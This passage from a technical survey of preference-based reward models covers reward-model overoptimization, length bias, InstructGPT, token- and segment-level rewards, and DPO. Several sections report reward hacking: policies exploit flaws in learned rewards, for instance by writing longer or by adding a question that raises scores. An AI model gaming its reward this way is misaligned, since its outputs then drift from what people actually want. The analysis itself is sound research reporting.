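The learned score is only an approximation, and Stiennon and colleagues tested how strongly a policy can be optimized against it. Using an earlier reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and had judges compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first, but with further optimization the judges liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores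 were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences.

The policies in this experiment drifted as far as about 250 nats from the reference model, while the two final policies were 14 and 18 nats away. The simulated arm in the Reacher experiments failed in a similar way, when training pushed it to speeds far beyond any in the data. Both failures can happen even with a good reward model, because reinforcement learning can push a policy toward behavior outside the data that the model wrongly scores highly.

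The same thing happens with scores that are not learned from comparisons, such as ROUGE, which automatically measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The researchers sampled many summaries from a model and kept the one with the highest score, using ROUGE in one test and the reward models in others. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

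In direct tests, both reward models nearly always gave a lower score to a summary that swapped the roles of the people involved. But on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model gave a summary a higher score about two thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time. The question probably accompanied good summaries in the training data, since more than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships, where people often ask for advice.

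### The effect of summary length

Because length could distort their results, Stiennon and colleagues kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens for supervised training and set 48 tokens as the limit for the task. The policies trained on comparisons still learned to write close to the limit. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and these models improved more on coverage than on any other aspect of quality.

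To estimate how much of the success came from length, the researchers fitted a formula to the judges' choices. In the notation used here, it is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + b · log(L_A / L_B)).

Here σ is the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model, q is the quality of each policy, L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two summaries, and b measures how strongly length affects the choice. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often A would win at the same length.

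For example, suppose two policies have the same quality, b is 2, and A's summaries are 25% longer. The formula then predicts that A wins 61% of the time, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Correcting for length lowered the win rate of Stiennon and colleagues' policies against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. The larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

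This is good evidence that the model had learned more than to write at length. The estimate of one third is a less certain measure of bias, because some of the extra words gave readers information they wanted, and the formula uses the same length effect for every policy. The estimate also covers a narrow range of lengths, and we can infer little from a preference for 45 tokens over 30 about how judges would choose between answers of 300 and 3,000 tokens.

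The reward model favored longer summaries more than the human judges did. In one test, people made small edits to improve a summary, and others compared the two versions without knowing which one had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, the judges preferred the edited version 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher just as often. When the edit made the summary shorter, the judges preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

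The gap was similar when both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. Judges picked the longer summary 57% of the time, and the reward model picked it 60%.

A reward model can learn such a preference without adding up any steps. It scores the entire text, so it can use length as well as tone or grammar, and using any feature that helps predict the judges' choices lowers its loss. If the longer text wins 57% of comparisons, a model that uses only length can match that rate by scoring the longer text 0.28 points higher. A policy that learns to write longer texts then scores higher on every prompt, including those where the extra words add nothing.

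This length bias differs from the survival bias of a robot with positive step rewards, which arises even if no judge ever favoured a long run. A whole-response reward learns its preference for length from the data, so better data can reduce it, for instance more pairs in which the shorter text is better. Later researchers measured the same bias in chatbots, whose answers vary far more in length.

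### From summaries to instructions

The third project applied the method to general requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the InstructGPT models from GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted stories, lists of ideas, rewritten paragraphs and answers to questions, among other things.

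About 40 contractors supplied the human data. A supervised model first learned to imitate written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

These pairs are not independent, because each response appears in up to eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass through the data was enough to make the reward model overfit, meaning that it memorized the training data and did worse on new cases. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also took less compute, because the model had to process each response only once.

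| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a story in a style; summarize | Summarize Reddit posts | Follow written instructions |
| Length of response | 24 tokens for stories, up to 75 for summaries | Up to 48 tokens | Depends on the instruction |
| Judge's task | Pick the best of four | Pick the better of two | Rank four to nine |
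| Human comparisons | About 5,000 choices per style, up to 60,000 per summary task | 64,832 pairs | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| Policy (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | Same size as the policy | 6 billion |

The paper calls its set-up a bandit environment, in which each response receives one score. The penalty for diverging from the supervised model still applies at each token, as before.

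Training on comparisons made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, an effect Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. This reversed most of the decline. Strengthening the penalty instead did not fully restore performance, and it greatly reduced the learned reward.

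Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. Contractors who had provided no training data had similar preferences. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

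InstructGPT also tended to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it generated an answer saying that nobody could predict this accurately and listing the factors involved. The researchers suspect this happened because they told the contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty. The answer was also long, although nobody had asked for length. Judges who reward caution, detail or coverage may unintentionally reward longer answers too.

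The human judgements also limited the models. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Usually only one person judged each comparison, to keep costs down. The models therefore learned something like the average taste of a small group, guided by instructions OpenAI had written.

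### Preference reward models in current training

All of these models are now far out of date, but their training procedure remains a common reference point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the sequence of imitation, reward model and penalized reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline, although the reward now often comes from other sources.

In mathematics and logic, a program can often check whether an answer is right. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on such checks as the dominant way to improve reasoning in these fields. The checks require no human comparisons, and a model can't earn reward just by sounding convincing. However, Sun and van der Schaar noted in 2025 that most tasks have no such check, so learned rewards are still needed.

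*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between preference-based reward models and checkable rewards. Preference-based models work for almost any task, but they require preference data, and it can be hard to tell why they give a particular score. Checkable rewards are reliable but can only be used when a program can check the outcome.

Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, are a newer option for open-ended tasks. A language model judges how well a response meets each criterion, and a program combines the judgements into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the reward easier to interpret but very dependent on the judging model's quality.

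Preference reward models are still used alongside these methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) uses one as the main reward for tasks where no program can check the response. Its training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

*RRC* (2026) uses 40,500 labelled preferences to train two kinds of reward model. The first outputs only a score, while the second, a generative reward model, can learn from the human judges' written explanations as well as their choices.

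*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that even when a program can check answers in place of a reward model, developers may also want to reward an answer's style or length. If two answers are both correct, for example, developers still have to decide whether the shorter one should get a higher reward.

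## Rewards for single tokens and for segments of text

The earlier robot and Atari systems received a reward for every step, but OpenAI's first language models trained on comparisons received one score for each finished text. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied step-by-step rewards to text, building on Christiano and colleagues and on T-REX and D-REX.

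They wanted to remove what they call a granularity mismatch. Judges compare whole texts, but a language model's training loss has a separate term for each token. Suppose a 50-token summary wins a comparison because of one phrase. A single score then raises the probability of all 50 tokens. Unimportant tokens also appear in losing summaries, so their effects tend to cancel over many comparisons, but learning which phrase mattered takes more samples. A reward for each token could credit the phrase directly, if the reward model has identified it correctly.

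### Token rewards from a ranking of texts

The reward model reads the prompt and the text so far and gives the next token a reward between 0 and 1. An aggregation function turns the token rewards into the text's score, e. Training adjusts the rewards until the scores reproduce a ranking of K texts for the same prompt. If text 1 is the best and text K the worst, the loss is minus the logarithm of

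P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(e_k) / [exp(e_k) + exp(e_{k+1}) + … + exp(e_K)].

The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all K texts, then the best of the remaining texts, and so on. The probability of the first choice has the same form that Ziegler and colleagues used for the best of four stories. If three texts score 2, 1 and 0 and are ranked in that order, the first choice has a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With two texts and a sum as the aggregation function, the loss is the same as in the work on clips.

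Ranking more texts at once made little difference. On a summarization task, the average of three ROUGE scores was 32.52 with two summaries per article, 32.63 with three and 32.64 with nine.

### Four ways to combine the rewards

Yang and colleagues explain the use of sums in robotics by the tasks, in which a robot should stand or walk for as long as possible. The equal length of the clips is at least as good an explanation, because a sum and an average then rank clips identically. Two summaries usually differ in length, and if all rewards are positive, every extra token raises the sum. They therefore added three alternatives. For a text of T tokens with rewards r₁ to r_T, the four functions are:

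- **Sum:** r₁ + … + r_T
- **Average:** C · (r₁ + … + r_T) / T
- **Soft maximum:** C · β · log[exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_T/β)]
- **Soft minimum:** −C · β · log[exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_T/β)]

C is the average length of the texts in the comparison, which keeps the average on roughly the same scale as the sum. The temperature β was 2 in most experiments. When β is close to zero, the soft maximum approaches C times the largest reward in the text, and the soft minimum approaches C times the smallest. A soft maximum with a small β would suit a task where one key word decides the quality.

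The paper illustrates the problem with two texts of 5 and 15 tokens in which every token has a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, so the longer text scores higher. With the average multiplied by C = 10, both texts score the same: 10 · 5/5 = 10 for the short one and 10 · 15/15 = 10 for the long one.

The example does not cover the other two functions, but their values can be calculated. The soft maximum is 20 · (log 5 + 0.5), or about 42, for the short text and 20 · (log 15 + 0.5), or about 64, for the long one. It therefore favours the longer text by about 22 points, over twice as much as the sum does. The soft minimum is about −22 for the short text and −44 for the long one, so it favours the shorter text by about 22 points.

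Token rewards between 0 and 1 can't make up for gaps of that size. If every token in the long text had a reward of 0, its soft maximum would be 54, while the short text can't score above 42. With β = 2, a text that is more than 65% longer than another scores higher under the soft maximum and lower under the soft minimum, whatever the two texts contain. Yet Yang and colleagues describe the soft minimum as unaffected by length. Dividing by T inside the logarithm would have removed the problem.

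At this temperature, the two functions also hardly act as a maximum or a minimum. Suppose one token out of five has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, so the average reward is 0.2. Without the factor C, and with the division by T that removes the length effect, the soft maximum is 0.24 and the soft minimum is 0.16. Both functions are therefore close to an average plus a large bonus or penalty for length.

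Averaging also has a weakness, because any token with a below-average reward lowers the score. If an answer is one sentence whose tokens earn 0.9 each, adding an equally long and useful caveat whose tokens earn 0.6 each lowers the average to 0.75. A policy trained to maximize this average would learn to leave the caveat out.

### How much of the bias comes from positive rewards

The argument against summing the rewards depends on their being positive, which they are here because Yang and colleagues restricted them to between 0 and 1. An untrained reward model with outputs near 0.5 would give the 5-token text a total of about 2.5 and the 15-token text about 7.5. It would then predict that a judge prefers the longer text 99% of the time.

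Training can correct this, but only by distorting the rewards. To rank the short text higher, the model has to give the long text's tokens an average reward less than a third of the short text's. The token rewards then depend partly on the length of the text, which makes them less reliable for judging which tokens are good.

If rewards could be negative, a new model with outputs near zero would at first score both texts about equally, and extra tokens could lower the sum as well as raise it. Because the texts differ in length, the comparisons would also determine the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine. Any remaining preference for long texts would then come mostly from the judges' choices. I think the restricted range causes most of the automatic bias in the example. D-REX had a similar problem when it mapped its rewards to values between 0 and 1.

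Summing token rewards would still be risky if they could be negative, because small errors in them add up over a long text. The experiments don't include a sum of unrestricted rewards, so they can't separate the effect of summing from the effect of restricting the rewards' range.

### Training the language model on token rewards

Yang and colleagues use two training objectives, depending on whether good example texts are available.

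Without examples, the model has to find good texts by trial and error. The method picks a random position in the text, samples a token from the model there, and raises that token's probability in proportion to its reward. A second term encourages variety, so the model doesn't converge on one text too early. Each update uses only the token's own reward and ignores the rewards of later tokens, even though an early word can restrict everything after it.

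When examples are available, the model learns to imitate them, and the token rewards determine how much each token counts. A token's weight is its reward divided by the sum of the rewards in the example. If three tokens have rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first counts three times as much in training as either of the others.

As in the Atari experiments, the reward model can become outdated as the policy improves, so Yang and colleagues refit it at regular intervals during the first half of training. Stopping the refitting halfway saved 25% to 30% of the computation without much loss in quality. Refitting helped when the language model began with almost no ability at the task. In summarization, where the model began with some ability, refitting raised the average ROUGE score only from 32.53 to 32.63.

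### Short prompts for a classifier

In the first experiment, the language model wrote five-token prompts for a second model, which used them to classify film reviews, business reviews or news stories. The researchers had no examples of good prompts. A formula ranked the prompts by how confidently the second model chose the right category with each one.

The prompts don't read like instructions. One of the best for film reviews was "guys filmmaker filmmaker rated Grade", which gave 94.2% accuracy. The method averaged 92.6% on film reviews, compared with 90.5% for RLPrompt, an earlier method that trains on one score for the entire prompt. On news stories it reached 82.8%, compared with RLPrompt's 79.7%.

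All prompts had five tokens, so the sum and the average are the same function here, and the experiment can't test claims about length. The soft maximum did slightly better than the average on news stories, at 83.3%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to key words such as "Tags" and "Category". I doubt this explanation, because the soft maximum at β = 2 is almost an average when all prompts are equally long. The difference is also smaller than the variation between runs.

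They then lengthened the prompts for film reviews, to test whether a single score becomes less useful when it has to cover more tokens:

| Length of prompt | Single score (RLPrompt) | Token rewards, averaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 90.5% | 92.6% | 2.1 points |
| 10 tokens | 75.8% | 86.0% | 10.2 points |
| 20 tokens | 65.2% | 80.9% | 15.7 points |

The growing difference fits the theory that single scores get harder to learn from as texts get longer. However, the researchers did not adjust RLPrompt's settings for longer prompts, which they acknowledge might have been necessary. Token rewards also became less effective with longer prompts. These prompts repeated a few words such as "Movie" many times, perhaps because the reward model kept rewarding a word that had helped once.

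### Summaries of news articles

The second experiment used two collections of news articles with reference summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The language model was T5-small, which was small even for 2023. During training, an automatic metric called Meteor, rather than people, ranked three generated summaries of each article by comparing them with the reference summary. The token rewards then served as weights in training the model to imitate the reference summaries.

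The table combines the example of 5 and 15 tokens with this experiment's scores on ROUGE-1, one of the three ROUGE metrics.

| Method | Score of 5 tokens | Score of 15 tokens | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | −22 | −44 | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Sum | 5 | 15 | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft maximum | 42 | 64 | 39.98 | 32.50 |
| One reward for the whole text | – | – | 40.20 | 32.56 |
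| Plain imitation | – | – | 38.88 | 31.79 |

The average scored higher than the sum by 0.24 points on CNN/DailyMail and by 0.35 on XSum. The scores varied by less than 0.1 across three training runs, so this small advantage is probably real.

It's less clear that length explains it. The soft maximum, which favours long texts most strongly, did worst. But the soft minimum favours short texts just as strongly, and it did almost as well as the average. Raising the soft minimum's temperature from 0.25 to 4 increased its length penalty sixteenfold, yet the average ROUGE score stayed between 32.47 and 32.51. Perhaps length mattered little because the three summaries of an article, which all came from the same model, were usually similar in length.

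The experiment also can't show whether a policy would exploit the sum by writing more, as survival bias led GAIL to hover over its landing site. The language model learned to imitate reference summaries, including their length, and got no reward for continuing. The results therefore show only how well a reward model learns from texts of different lengths.

The comparison with a single reward per text is better evidence for token rewards. Replacing token rewards with one reward for the whole text lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.74 on CNN/DailyMail and by 1.06 on XSum. Even the sum did better than a single reward. However, the single reward served as one weight for an entire reference summary, so it could only make the model imitate some summaries more than others. When OpenAI used whole-response rewards, by contrast, the model wrote its own texts and learned from their scores.

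Yang and colleagues tested their method against reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm most often used with learned reward models. They used a larger version of T5 and asked 20 people to rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5. Their method averaged 3.61, compared with 3.17 for PPO after supervised training and 3.88 for the reference summaries. It is unclear from the study which part of the method produced the improvement over PPO.

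### Learning the weights as well

A system can learn how much each step matters instead of using an aggregation function chosen in advance. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) did this for simulated robots. Its network gives each step a reward, which can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and a weight, which depends on the whole clip. The clip's score is the weighted sum of its rewards.

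The weights are positive and add up to 1 because the network computes them by averaging several sets of positive numbers that each add up to 1. The weighted sum is therefore a weighted average, so in principle the same function could score texts of different lengths without favouring the longer one. This hardly mattered for the clips, which all had 100 steps, or about three seconds.

The researchers themselves compared the clips, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, agents reached an average score of 49 with this method, compared with 20 with ordinary summed rewards and 59 with the true reward. A version with memory but equal weights reached 24. The weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

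Kim and colleagues use the weights only while learning the reward. The policy then trains on the unweighted rewards, so a step that decided the judge's choice counts no more than any other step with the same reward. This worked well in their experiments, but the policy that maximizes the unweighted return may not be the one whose clips get the highest weighted scores.

### Cutting a text into segments

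A token is often only part of a word. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Brit", "cod" and "neo" from the vocabulary of Llama 3.1. The value of such a fragment depends on what comes next, but a reward model that reads from left to right assigns the reward using only the text so far. The paper therefore gives each reward to a text segment, a short run of tokens that forms a meaningful unit.

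The method uses the language model's own uncertainty to divide text into segments. The first token of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the tokens that follow it. At each position, the method calculates the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. It starts a new segment when the entropy exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. Six equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.79 nats, just enough to start a new segment, while four have only 1.39.

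Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25 produced segments of about 10 to 22 tokens on average. A cutoff of 1.5 produced shorter segments and worse results.

The reward model learns from ordinary comparisons of two responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss. A response's score is the average of its segment rewards. Yin and colleagues chose the average because preferred responses in their data seemed to have better segments on average, not because they had compared it with other functions.

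PPO trains the language model on these rewards after two adjustments. The first corrects for a segment's location, because opening phrases such as greetings tend to receive low rewards even in good answers. Using 60,000 examples from the comparison data, the program estimates the mean and spread of rewards at each relative position in a response, then subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. If it subtracted the average reward of all segments instead, an ordinary greeting would count as a mistake and the model would learn to skip it. The second adjustment divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so a reward of 2 for a ten-token segment becomes 0.2 per token.

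### Learned as an average and optimized as a sum

Yin and colleagues use the average of the rewards when fitting them to the comparisons, but PPO maximizes their sum. Summing is convenient because standard PPO software adds up rewards, but the policy is then optimized for a different objective from the one used to fit the rewards.

Ignoring the adjustments, suppose one answer has 5 segments with a reward of 0.5 each, and another has 20 segments with a reward of 0.2 each. The averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so the reward model predicts that a judge will prefer the short answer. The sums are 2.5 and 4, so PPO favors the long one.

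The mismatch also makes the undetermined constant matter again. Adding a constant to every segment's reward doesn't change the predictions, which are based on averages, but it does change the sum that PPO maximizes. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether writing one more segment should raise or lower the total reward.

The location correction fills this gap. It sets the reward of a typical segment to about zero, so continuing raises the total reward only if the new segment is better than usual for its place. This rule is sensible, but it comes from the designers rather than from the judges' preferences. As a side effect, when the policy improves, its segments will tend to score higher than those in the original data, so it can also increase its total reward by writing more segments.

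In the ablations, removing the correction lowered the length-controlled win rate on one benchmark from 31.1% to 19.6% and lengthened the average answer from 2,257 to 2,446 characters. Two simpler corrections, which used the same mean and spread at every position, gave results similar to using no correction. All three alternatives did worse than a single reward for the whole response, which reached 27.1%, so segment rewards helped only with the original correction.

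The way a segment's reward was spread over its tokens also affected the length of answers. Giving the whole reward to one token and zero to the rest leaves the total unchanged, but answers grew to 2,666 characters. Repeating the full reward at every token shortened them to 1,795. Yin and colleagues suggest that some very long answers contain segments with strongly negative rewards, which the zeros dilute and the repetition amplifies. Details of training unrelated to judges' preferences can therefore make a model's answers longer or shorter.

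### Segments compared with tokens and whole responses

For the main experiments, Yin and colleagues trained reward models on a public collection of about 700,000 comparisons and then used PPO to train three language models. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The length-controlled win rate corrects for answer length, much like the correction Stiennon and colleagues made for summaries.

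| Starting model | What receives a reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct (3.8 billion parameters) | Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| | Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| | Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| | Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 27.2% | 1,940 |
| Phi3.1-mini SFT (3.8 billion) | Whole response | 19.4% | 14.8% | 19.5% | 1,542 |
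| | Segment | 26.2% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 1,795 |
| | Token | 22.5% | 19.3% | 23.2% | 1,687 |
| Llama-3 SFT (8 billion) | Whole response | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.7% | 2,218 |
| | Segment | 25.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% | 2,264 |
| | Token | 23.8% | 20.9% | 26.0% | 1,744 |

The character counts are for AlpacaEval. Segment rewards scored highest on every win rate, including the length-controlled one, so longer answers don't explain the whole advantage. Per-token rewards were less consistent, beating whole-response rewards with two of the models but losing to them on Arena-Hard with Phi3-mini. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

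In January 2025, Yang and colleagues added some of these results to their 2023 paper as evidence for token-level training. The row labeled "Token" is the per-token baseline, not the segment method, which the update also announces as a new proposal. For the Llama-3 model, that row lists 23.84 on AlpacaEval and 26.0 on Arena-Hard, the same as the per-token results in the table, while the segment method scored 25.11 and 30.4. For Llama-3.1 Instruct, the update lists 45.81 for "Token", which presumably also means the per-token baseline, and 40.77 for whole-response rewards. It leaves out Phi3-mini, the model with the mixed results.

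Yin and colleagues also tried two hybrids with Phi3-mini. In one, they used the segment reward model but gave PPO only its average score at the end of the response. This policy scored 27.2% on AlpacaEval with length control, about the same as one trained with an ordinary whole-response reward model. They conclude that the benefit comes from the more frequent rewards during training. But this hybrid also differs from the full method in maximizing an average rather than a sum. A fairer test would have given the policy the sum of the corrected segment rewards at the end of the response.

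The other hybrid used an ordinary reward model, trained to score only finished responses, to give a reward at the end of every segment. Performance fell sharply to 14.4%, with answers of only 691 characters. Such a model's outputs in the middle of a text are evidently a poor source of rewards.

### The case for a single score

The clear advantage of a whole-response reward over these methods is that the policy trains on the same score that the reward model learned to predict from the comparisons. No undetermined constant affects response length, and there is no need to choose an aggregation function or a correction for location.

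Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both infer token and segment rewards from judgements of whole texts, so these rewards also contain no new information about what judges want. They can only make the existing information easier to learn from. If judges marked the good and bad phrases, finer rewards would convey information that a single score can't.

PPO already does some of this. As well as the policy, it trains a value model that predicts the final reward from the unfinished text. If the prediction drops after a token, PPO makes that token less likely, so tokens receive different signals even when the only reward comes at the end. Yang and colleagues object that these predictions are unreliable, and that discounting shrinks the final reward at early tokens. The first objection is more serious, because language models are usually trained without discounting. Guo, Xu and colleagues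 (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, also consider the value model hard to train accurately. But they find a single signal for the whole response too coarse, so they estimate the contribution of segments instead.

Theorists have studied the related question of whether a learner needs feedback on every step of a reasoning task or only on the outcome. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They infer that any practical advantage of step-by-step feedback probably comes from limitations of current algorithms.

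A polynomial factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for a chain of n steps, learning from the final answer alone takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from feedback on every step, because a learner who sees only a wrong final answer has to find out which step caused it. This ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two results are compatible, since n/ln n is smaller than n and so within a polynomial factor. The gap disappears if all the systems that might have produced the chains have identical intermediate steps.

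Both results concern real feedback on individual steps, so they provide little support for token rewards that a model infers from whole-text comparisons. They do suggest that judgements of individual parts of long texts would be worth collecting, if people could provide them reliably.

Models can also learn to judge individual steps without step-level rewards. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes down its thoughts before predicting an outcome and earns reward only for the prediction. If its predictions are accurate and the outcome depends closely on whether each step was correct, the thoughts must contain information about the steps. The argument fails if the model can predict the outcome from a superficial cue, or if the outcome depends only loosely on the steps. This dependence is often loose for chatbot answers, because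 a judge may prefer an answer with a wrong sentence in it.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, offers a way to get useful numbers for every token while keeping the single score. He first measured how well ordinary reward models score unfinished texts. When given only the first half of each of two responses, most models scored the preferred one higher about half the time, which is no better than guessing, compared with 84% to 94% of the time for complete responses.

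His method adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalizes the difference between the model's output at each token and its final score, and the other penalizes jumps in the output between neighbouring tokens. The output at each token then approximates the expected final score given the text so far. For the largest model, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5%. In these data, the first halves of two responses are therefore usually enough to predict which response will be preferred, perhaps partly because of their style.

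The change in the model's output after each token can serve as that token's reward. Suppose the outputs after four tokens are 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.4, which add up to the final score of 0.6. The rewards add up to the final score for any number of tokens, so a longer text gains nothing merely from its length. In one test with a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, the model's output dropped sharply when an answer contained a 10 instead of an 8. It also dropped when another answer continued to an eleventh number.

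Nikulkov then trained language models with PPO, using the new reward model both for the final reward and as the basis of the value model. An automatic judge preferred the resulting model's answers in 33.7% of comparisons and a conventionally trained model's answers in 34.3%, with the rest undecided. The answers were no better, but one version of the method reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

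This result weakens the argument that a lack of guidance at individual tokens holds back whole-response training. The policy ended up no better, even though its value model judged unfinished texts well from the first step. The results of Yin and colleagues support the argument, but their method also changes what the policy maximizes. Nikulkov leaves using token-by-token changes as rewards to future work. Such an experiment could test more frequent rewards while keeping their total equal to the score learned from the comparisons.

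## Direct preference optimization and the sum over tokens

Most of the methods described so far learn a reward from comparisons and then train a policy on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged the two steps. The method, DPO, adjusts a language model until its own probabilities account for the judges' choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO spread quickly. In early 2024, nine of the top ten models on a public leaderboard of open models had been trained with it, according to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024).

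### From the penalized objective to a classification loss

DPO starts from the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used, a score minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The best policy under that objective is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

As before, π is the policy and ρ the reference model. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt x add up to 1. Computing it would mean scoring every text the model could write, so the formula is hard to use directly. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

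r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels. If the judge preferred response w to response l, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / ρ(l|x)]).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π/ρ), known as the implicit reward, in place of the reward model's output.

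In the earlier example with two possible responses, the second scored one point higher, and with β = 1 its probability rose from 10% to 23.2%. We can recover the one-point difference from these probabilities alone. The log ratio is log(0.232/0.1) = 0.84 for the second response and log(0.768/0.9) = −0.16 for the first, and the difference is 1.

Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Each step then pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. As with a reward model, the push is strongest when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

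Writing the reward in this form does not restrict what the model can learn. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent in this way to one of the form β log(π/ρ). In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

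A drawback of this simplification is that DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and not from new texts that the policy writes during training. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem under which methods like DPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the best one. They also note that DPO enforces the penalty only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy before it gets there.

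### The same loss, token by token

Like the penalty towards the reference model, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

β · Σ log[π(token) / ρ(token)],

where the sum runs over all tokens in the response, and each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. DPO's score for a text is a sum of per-token scores, just like the score of a robot clip.

The original derivation treats the whole response as one action. *From r to Q* reaches the same loss from a model in which every token has its own reward. This requires that both responses start from the same prompt and finish with an end token, and that appending a token involves no chance. Under these conditions the best policy satisfies

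β log[π(token) / ρ(token)] = reward of the token + V(after) − V(before).

V is the value of an unfinished text, which is the future reward minus the penalty that the best policy can expect from that point. A token's score is therefore its own reward plus the change in V from adding it.

Suppose a prompt has a value of 1, and the three tokens of an answer receive rewards of 0, 0 and 2. The value rises to 1.5 after the first token and 1.8 after the second, and is zero at the end. The token scores are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 1 because the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward of 2 minus the prompt's value of 1. Both answers in a comparison share the same prompt, so its value cancels too, as Z(x) did.

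Nikulkov's token rewards, which are changes in a predicted final score, add up in a similar way. In theory, both sums are harmless. If DPO fits the judges' preferences perfectly, a long answer gets a high total only when its total reward is high. Problems come from imperfect fitting and from what the judges reward.

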